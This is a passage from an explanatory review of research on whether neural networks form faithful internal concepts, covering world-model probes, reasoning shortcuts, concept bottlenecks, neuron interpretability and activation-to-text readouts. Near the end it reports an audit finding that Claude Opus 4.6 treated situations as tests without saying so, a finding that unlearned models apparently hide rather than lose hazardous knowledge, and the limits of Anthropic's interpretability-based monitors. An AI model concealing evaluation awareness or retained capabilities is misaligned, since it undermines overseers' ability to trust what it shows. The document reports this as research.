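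Both networks almost always predict a legal turn, but this proves little. Vafa and colleagues illustrate why with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random knows nothing about the board, yet more than 99% of the time its move is legal, because columns are rarely full. They therefore used three more demanding tests:

- *Compression*: if two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should accept the same continuations after both.
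- *Distinction*: if two routes lead to different situations, the network should recognise continuations that are possible in only one of them.
- *Detours*: if the researchers replace some of the network's turns with other legal ones, it should still find a legal route to the destination.

| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% |
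| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score (recall) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced at random | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% replaced | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% replaced | 0% | 74% |

When there are no detours, 97% of the routes planned by the network trained on shortest routes are the shortest possible, but the network fails after very few detours. Comparing it with the network trained on random walks does not isolate the effect of its internals, because the random-walk network was about 17 times larger and learned from about 30 times as many routes. Random walks also wander, so a detour is less unusual for a network trained on them.

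Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the network trained on random walks had come nowhere near recovering the street map. The map they reconstructed from its routes contained streets with impossible directions. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same network and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, a simple readout detected the taxi's presence at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the activation pattern for the taxi's current intersection with that for another. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn suited the new position in more than half of the trials.

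Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to the network's unreliable tracking of its position on that map. Patterns for different intersections overlap, and the pattern for the current one weakens on long rides that are still far from the destination, a situation that is very rare in training. Adding the correct pattern after every move raised success on their detour test from 63.1% to 71.9% and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Wrong turns alone therefore cannot show whether a network lacks a concept or has it but uses it unreliably.

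The network trained on shortest routes does have a poor map. Only 12.7% of intersections met the same 90% standard, and the network failed every detour test that Beckmann and colleagues gave it. Vafa and colleagues had found that a probe of this network located the taxi correctly in 91% of examples. Busy intersections may explain much of the difference between 12.7% and 91%, since they carry more weight in an average over examples than in a count of intersections.

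Changes in training can improve these results. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) finds that predicting several turns at once improves compression and makes a network trained on shortest routes more robust to occasional detours. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. In a comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, this method raised the share of street connections that a probe could recover from 82% to 95%, but detour success rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%. A better map may help little if the network's main problem is finding its position on the map.

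### Learning a new task from a few examples

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test a network by how it learns something new. Their *inductive-bias probe* works as follows for the board game Othello:

1. Decide which inputs share a state. Here, two sequences of moves share a state if they lead to the same board.
2. Invent a task by assigning 0 or 1 to each board at random.
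3. Train a copy of the network on 100 examples of the task.
4. Record its predictions for other sequences of moves.
5. Repeat with 100 invented tasks.

A network that relies on the board should give the same answer to different sequences that lead to the same board, whatever the task. It should also often give different answers for different boards. The probe scores these two tendencies separately, with 1 as the perfect score for each.

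Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network to predict Othello moves and compared each with an untrained version. Training did not improve the transformer's score for treating identical boards alike (0.70, compared with 0.71 untrained), and it lowered the score for distinguishing different boards from 0.84 to 0.62. The second score also fell for the other four types. All five were especially likely to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A network they trained to output the whole board often produced a wrong board that still had the right set of legal moves.

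This resembles the bottleneck model that merged all even digits when its only task was to predict parity. In both cases, the network tends to merge situations that call for the same answer. But a network can group situations together and still distinguish them. The taxi network trained on random walks also has similar patterns for intersections with the same legal turns, yet a readout can distinguish nearly all of them. Beckmann and colleagues found that this arrangement helps, because if the network confuses two such intersections, its next turn is usually still legal.

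The probe's best-known application is to planetary orbits. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. When they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, its predictions were poor. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers searched for formulas to describe the transformer's force predictions in five samples of solar systems and found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. The same search found Newton's law in predictions from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

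*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes part of this failure to the original set-up, which divided the coordinates into thousands of separate tokens, making it hard to learn which positions are close together. With that fixed, a transformer given a long stretch of the orbit learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did, while one given only the last two positions learned to calculate forces, as Newton did. The experiment used a simplified task, with one time interval instead of two, but it shows that a network can predict accurately with either method, and that the length of the history it is given can determine which one it learns.

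### What follows from poor internals

The strongest evidence that internals affect robustness comes from the taxi network trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues changed only its activations, and it handled detours better, so differences in training data or network size can't explain the improvement. But the gain was only about nine percentage points, and it came from a clearer signal of the taxi's position rather than a better map.

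The evidence about transfer is correlational. Vafa and colleagues gave their Othello networks three new tasks, such as deciding which player had more pieces on the board. Networks that scored better on the inductive-bias probe also learned these tasks better. But the networks had different architectures, which may have affected both their probe scores and how well they learned the tasks.

In the orbit experiment, a network failed to adapt to a closely related task, and Sheppard and colleagues link regular activations to faster learning. It is still a conjecture that the irregular skull network would learn a new picture more slowly, or that similar irregularities limit creativity and continual learning in large models.

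All of these tests still need a standard. The experimenter chooses a set of tasks instead of a list of concepts, as with the changed traffic rule for SDD-OIA. The inductive-bias probe requires fewer choices because it does not need concept names, a particular layer or a readout. But the experimenter still has to decide which inputs share a state, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

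The same network's concepts can be judged good or bad depending on the tasks used to test them. A network that treats Othello boards alike whenever they allow the same moves would do well on new tasks about legal moves and badly on tasks about counting pieces. A network that fits ellipses has a good model of orbits for predicting where a planet will be next month, but a poor one for working out the force on it.

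## Observations of large pretrained models

Training a network only to predict "stop" or "go" does not reward it for distinguishing pedestrians from red lights. Large pretrained models learn from captions, web pages and other material in which people use different words for the two, so they might acquire better concepts without concept annotations. Marconato and colleagues write that it remains unclear whether or how abstract concepts arise in neural networks, but the theory of reasoning shortcuts gives some reason for optimism.

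### Why broad training might help

When developers supply a network with a rule, they can reduce reasoning shortcuts by training it on several tasks or by annotating concepts. Pretraining resembles both, because predicting the words of a caption amounts to many small tasks, and a caption that mentions a pedestrian works as a rough concept annotation.

The two-concept driving rule shows what this could achieve in the best case. With only "stop" and "go" as labels, 27 remappings fit the data. Suppose the model must also predict whether a caption mentions a pedestrian, and captions always mention a pedestrian when one is present. The scene with only a red light then has a unique combination of answers, which leaves 1 × 1 × 2² = 4 remappings. If captions also mention every red light, only the correct remapping remains.

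Real captions are far less complete. Someone may caption a picture of forty pedestrians "rush hour in Milan". Web text also has no traffic rule linking concepts to answers, so the count applies only by analogy. If developers later train the model on "stop" and "go" alone, it may lose a distinction it had learned but doesn't need for those labels. CLIP's low concept scores in rsbench don't show whether pretraining helps, because the readout was unreliable.

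### Pretrained models as concept annotators

A more direct test is to let a pretrained model do the annotating. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), Debole, Passerini and colleagues examined bottleneck models that learn their concepts from a vision-language model instead of from people. They compared three designs on three image datasets:

- *Language in a Bottle* has no concept extractor of its own. It uses CLIP's scores for how well an image matches a written description of each concept.
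- *Label-free* bottleneck models train an extractor to reproduce such scores.
- *Vision-language-guided* bottleneck models learn from yes-or-no labels by Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from written descriptions. It also marks where each object is, which helps to filter out poor detections.

Other researchers often ask a language model to propose the concepts as well. Debole and colleagues gave every design the concept list from the human annotations, so a poor list could not explain poor results.

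The researchers measured concept accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that an image with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. Like high probe accuracy, a high AUC does not show that a model distinguishes two concepts, so they added three more measures.

The first covers *leakage*, which occurs when a concept's score carries information about the label that the concept itself does not contain. They sorted the concepts from least to most correlated with the label, then trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the first concept, the first two, and so on. They did this once with the true concept values and once with the model's. The leakage score is

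average of max(F1 from model's concepts − F1 from true concepts, 0) ÷ (1 − average F1 from true concepts).

Suppose a driving model's concepts are "daylight", "rain" and "pedestrian", and only pedestrians matter for the label. With true values, the three classifiers might have F1 scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. If the model's concepts give 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the leakage is 0.7, because its "daylight" and "rain" scores contain information about pedestrians.

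A *disentanglement* score measures whether each learned concept is informative about only one true concept. For learned concept i, it is

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_k P_ij,

where k is the number of concepts and P_ij is the share of the unit's predictive value that concerns true concept j. With two concepts, a unit that is equally informative about pedestrians and red lights scores 0. A 90/10 split scores about 0.53, and a unit that is informative about only one of them scores 1. The remaining measure looks for correlations between learned concepts that the true concepts do not have.

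Debole and colleagues found that annotations from vision-language models could differ considerably from human annotations, even when experts wrote the concept descriptions. The bottleneck models often predicted the right labels from low-quality concepts, and accurate concepts did not always score well on the other measures.

This resembles a joint reasoning shortcut, since a learned final layer turns poor concepts into correct labels. But most such designs train the concepts before the final layer, so the errors in the concepts come from the annotating model or from the attempt to copy it, not from pressure to predict the labels. CLIP and Grounding DINO are several years old, and newer models may annotate better. The experiments show that pretraining did not guarantee good concepts in these systems, but they don't show how much it improved the concepts compared with training on labels alone.

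### Right answers from wrong symbols

Developers can also prompt a large model to name the concepts in an image, then use a program they supply to compute the answer from those concepts. In 2025, Stein and colleagues used the term *symbol hallucination* for cases in which such a system reaches the right answer with badly grounded symbols. For example, if an image shows a pedestrian but no red light, the model might report a red light and no pedestrian. A program that stops for either would still correctly return "stop".

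Here the concepts and the rule are explicit again, so we can compare the symbols with annotations and see that they are wrong. The error resembles a reasoning shortcut but has a different cause. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, "red light" is the name of an output whose meaning depends on training, and the labels don't determine that meaning. A pretrained model has already learned how people use the words, so the same error may be a perceptual mistake that doesn't recur in the next frame. One correct answer is also little evidence that the model meets the formal definition of a reasoning shortcut, which requires correct labels for every concept combination in the training support.

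Reasoning shortcuts and perception errors need different remedies. A more specific rule can remove the ambiguity that causes a shortcut, but it won't help a model notice a pedestrian in the dark. To tell the two problems apart, a developer could run the system on many annotated frames and check whether it misreads the same scenes in the same way. If the developer then trains the model further by rewarding only correct final answers, the shortcut can return, because the model gets the same reward for stopping whatever its reason.

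Many current vision-language models write out their reasoning before answering, without any formal program. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) used another vision-language model to judge whether the visual claims in that reasoning were true. The judge described the image, split the reasoning into steps, and classified each step as perception ("there is a dog on the left") or as reasoning from earlier claims. It checked only the perception steps against the image.

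The researchers found that answer accuracy was a poor guide to the accuracy of the visual claims. Some correct answers followed false claims, and some wrong answers followed accurate ones. They compared several judges with two human annotators on 300 examples. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had a correlation of 0.93 with the annotators on which steps concerned perception, but only 0.69 on whether those steps were accurate. The researchers treat anything above 0.6 as acceptable, but at 0.69 some of the apparent errors may be the judge's.

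Uppaal and colleagues also had the model rewrite each perception step that a detector flagged as false, then continue from the corrected text. This reduced the rate of false visual claims and maintained or, often, improved answer accuracy. The result does not establish how much the model relied on what it wrote. Accuracy might have improved consistently if the false claims had usually determined the answers, but correcting a claim could not improve the accuracy of an answer that was already right.

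### Written steps and internal concepts

The reasoning steps a model writes can differ from the concepts in its activations. A model that writes "red light" for a pedestrian may have confused the two internally. It may also have represented the pedestrian correctly but produced the wrong words, or computed the answer in a way the text does not describe. Uppaal and colleagues point out that a model can go directly from its internal features to the answer and produce the reasoning as a justification.

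In *From Perception to Integration*, Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) examined both levels in four open vision-language models with roughly four to twelve billion parameters, using simple generated scenes with known answers. One composite question was which side of a picture had more red circles when other shapes partly hid some of them. The table gives the models' average accuracy when they answered without written reasoning.

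| Task | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Name the colour of a marked shape | 99.1% | 25% |
| Say where one shape is relative to another | 96.7% | 25% |
| Say which side has more dots | 80.9% | 50% |
| Identify a partly hidden shape | 77.9% | 25% |
| Composite question | 58.6% | 50% |

The composite scenes came in pairs with opposite correct answers, and the models got both right in only 21.0% of pairs. Given their 58.6% accuracy on single scenes, this implies that they gave the same answer to both scenes in about three quarters of the pairs, which guaranteed one correct answer in each of those pairs. Accuracy on single scenes alone would have made this look like partial success.

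For the four simpler tasks, linear probes could read the relevant concept from several layers. Swapping activations between matched images shifted the models' answers in early and middle layers, so the models used at least some of that information. In late layers, the concepts often remained readable even though swapping no longer had a consistent effect. Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in combining the judgments. However, the composite question also requires recognising hidden shapes and comparing quantities, which the models got wrong about a fifth of the time, and these errors may explain some of the decline. Either way, fairly good concepts led to wrong answers, which is the reverse of a reasoning shortcut.

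Written reasoning raised average accuracy on the composite question to 75.5%, but the models could often answer correctly well before they finished writing. On MMStar, a standard benchmark, the researchers trained a detector to stop the reasoning once the model seemed ready to answer. This removed 79.1% of the reasoning on average and raised accuracy by about three percentage points. In those cases the model did not need the later steps to answer, so an error in one of them would be weak evidence about the concepts behind the answer.

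### Unstated steps between facts

Some questions require an intermediate fact that the answer doesn't mention. To name the country where the author of *Dracula* was born, a person would first recall that Bram Stoker wrote it and then that he was born in Ireland. Stoker is the *bridging entity*, and researchers call such questions *multi-hop*.

Jiang and Bansal showed in 2019 that models often answered multi-hop questions without identifying the bridge, the intermediate entity that connects the question to the answer. The models had documents to read and could match words in the question directly to the sentence that contained the answer. When the researchers added documents in which this shortcut led to a different answer, accuracy fell substantially, even though the original answer was still correct.

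A reasoning shortcut in our sense requires a wrong bridge, so a missing one does not quite qualify. Suppose a model recalls Oscar Wilde instead of Stoker. It still answers "Ireland" because both men were born there. The author is the concept and "country of birth" is the rule. As with the driving rule, different concept values lead to the same label. The mistake matters if someone then asks which other novels the author wrote.

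When a language model answers in a single word, the output doesn't reveal errors in its intermediate reasoning, so researchers look for the intermediate steps in the model's activations. The *Jacobian lens* turns the activations of an intermediate layer into words. It is a linear map fitted by averaging, over many positions in text, how small changes in that layer affect later computation. Some positions add a lot of noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, fits a map to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. In their tests, it recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They present the work as preliminary.

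If the lens returned "Stoker", researchers would still have to check whether the model used the name. They could replace that representation with one for Mary Shelley and see whether the answer changes to "England".

Methods like this matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

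### Whether single neurons mix concepts

Bortolotti and colleagues worried about a filter that responds to both red lights and pedestrians. Many researchers have long thought that *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are common. *NeuronScope* (2026), which introduces a method for describing them, still takes this view. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

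Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* divides each neuron into two "poles", one for positive and one for negative activations, and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand another 2–4%. Three years earlier, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable by its most generous measure.

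Cammarata argues that most neurons that appear to mix concepts started with one idea and expanded from it. In one case, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both.

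These percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so its job looks broader if weak activations are included. Cammarata regards the figures as a rough guide. *Media Monitor* also reports criticism from Chris Potts of Stanford University and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center. Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Hilton estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings.

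A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata et al., 2026), gives more systematic evidence by tracing what activates each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and how later parts of the network use its output. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

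Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the network's specialised blocks increased its prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai, repeated this kind of test on 23 open models. Within the same limit on the loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. This makes a large model's computation harder to follow, but it doesn't contradict the finding that most neurons have one main function.

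Separate work at Anthropic looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of only what activates them. In a transformer, each of these neurons adds a fixed vector to the network's running activations, scaled by how strongly it fires. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" for two questions with little in common, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel.

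### What a single job shows about grounding

Like the "John" neuron, the filter that worried Bortolotti and colleagues has a single, easily described job if we judge it by its effect on the output. It adds "stop" for both pedestrians and red lights. But the ambulance's designers could not use it to tell people from traffic signals. The Anthropic result therefore makes arbitrary mixtures less likely, but it does not rule out the relevant kind here, in which two concepts share a neuron because they call for the same action.

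Cammarata's work on image models suggests a similar limitation. Cammarata finds that neurons in networks with fewer neurons cover broader concepts, so one neuron might respond to many kinds of car. Larger networks have separate neurons for specific cars. Both kinds of neuron are "clean" in Cammarata's sense, but the broad one merges concepts that another task might need to distinguish.

High accuracy against random text does not rule out that a neuron merges two concepts. If a neuron responds to both pedestrians and red lights, the description "pedestrians" could still pass the test, because few random passages mention a red light. A "pedestrian" probe can likewise do well against random frames.

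A network can have good concepts even if some of its neurons represent several things, because other neurons can resolve the ambiguity. For example, if one neuron holds the sum of two concepts and another holds their difference, the pair determines both concepts. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to that fact. To judge whether a network has a usable concept of a pedestrian, we therefore need to examine groups of neurons on annotated scenes as well as individual neurons.

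If most neurons have functions that can be described, researchers have an easier place to start. Shone and Dunlap tested this in a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). They selected neurons by their descriptions and used them, without further training, to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also examined models other developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model's wrong answers are not good evidence that it lacks a concept.

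### How far researchers trust the readouts

Some newer readouts produce whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they helped reveal cases in which the model treated a situation as a test but did not write that it was one. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

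The training objective allows something much like a joint reasoning shortcut. If the first model always wrote "red light" for pedestrians and "pedestrian" for red lights, and the second model reversed the swap, the reconstruction would be just as good. Both models start as copies of the model under study, so the words begin with roughly their ordinary meanings and a complete swap seems unlikely. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

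Anthropic already uses such methods. Lindsey writes that the company's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
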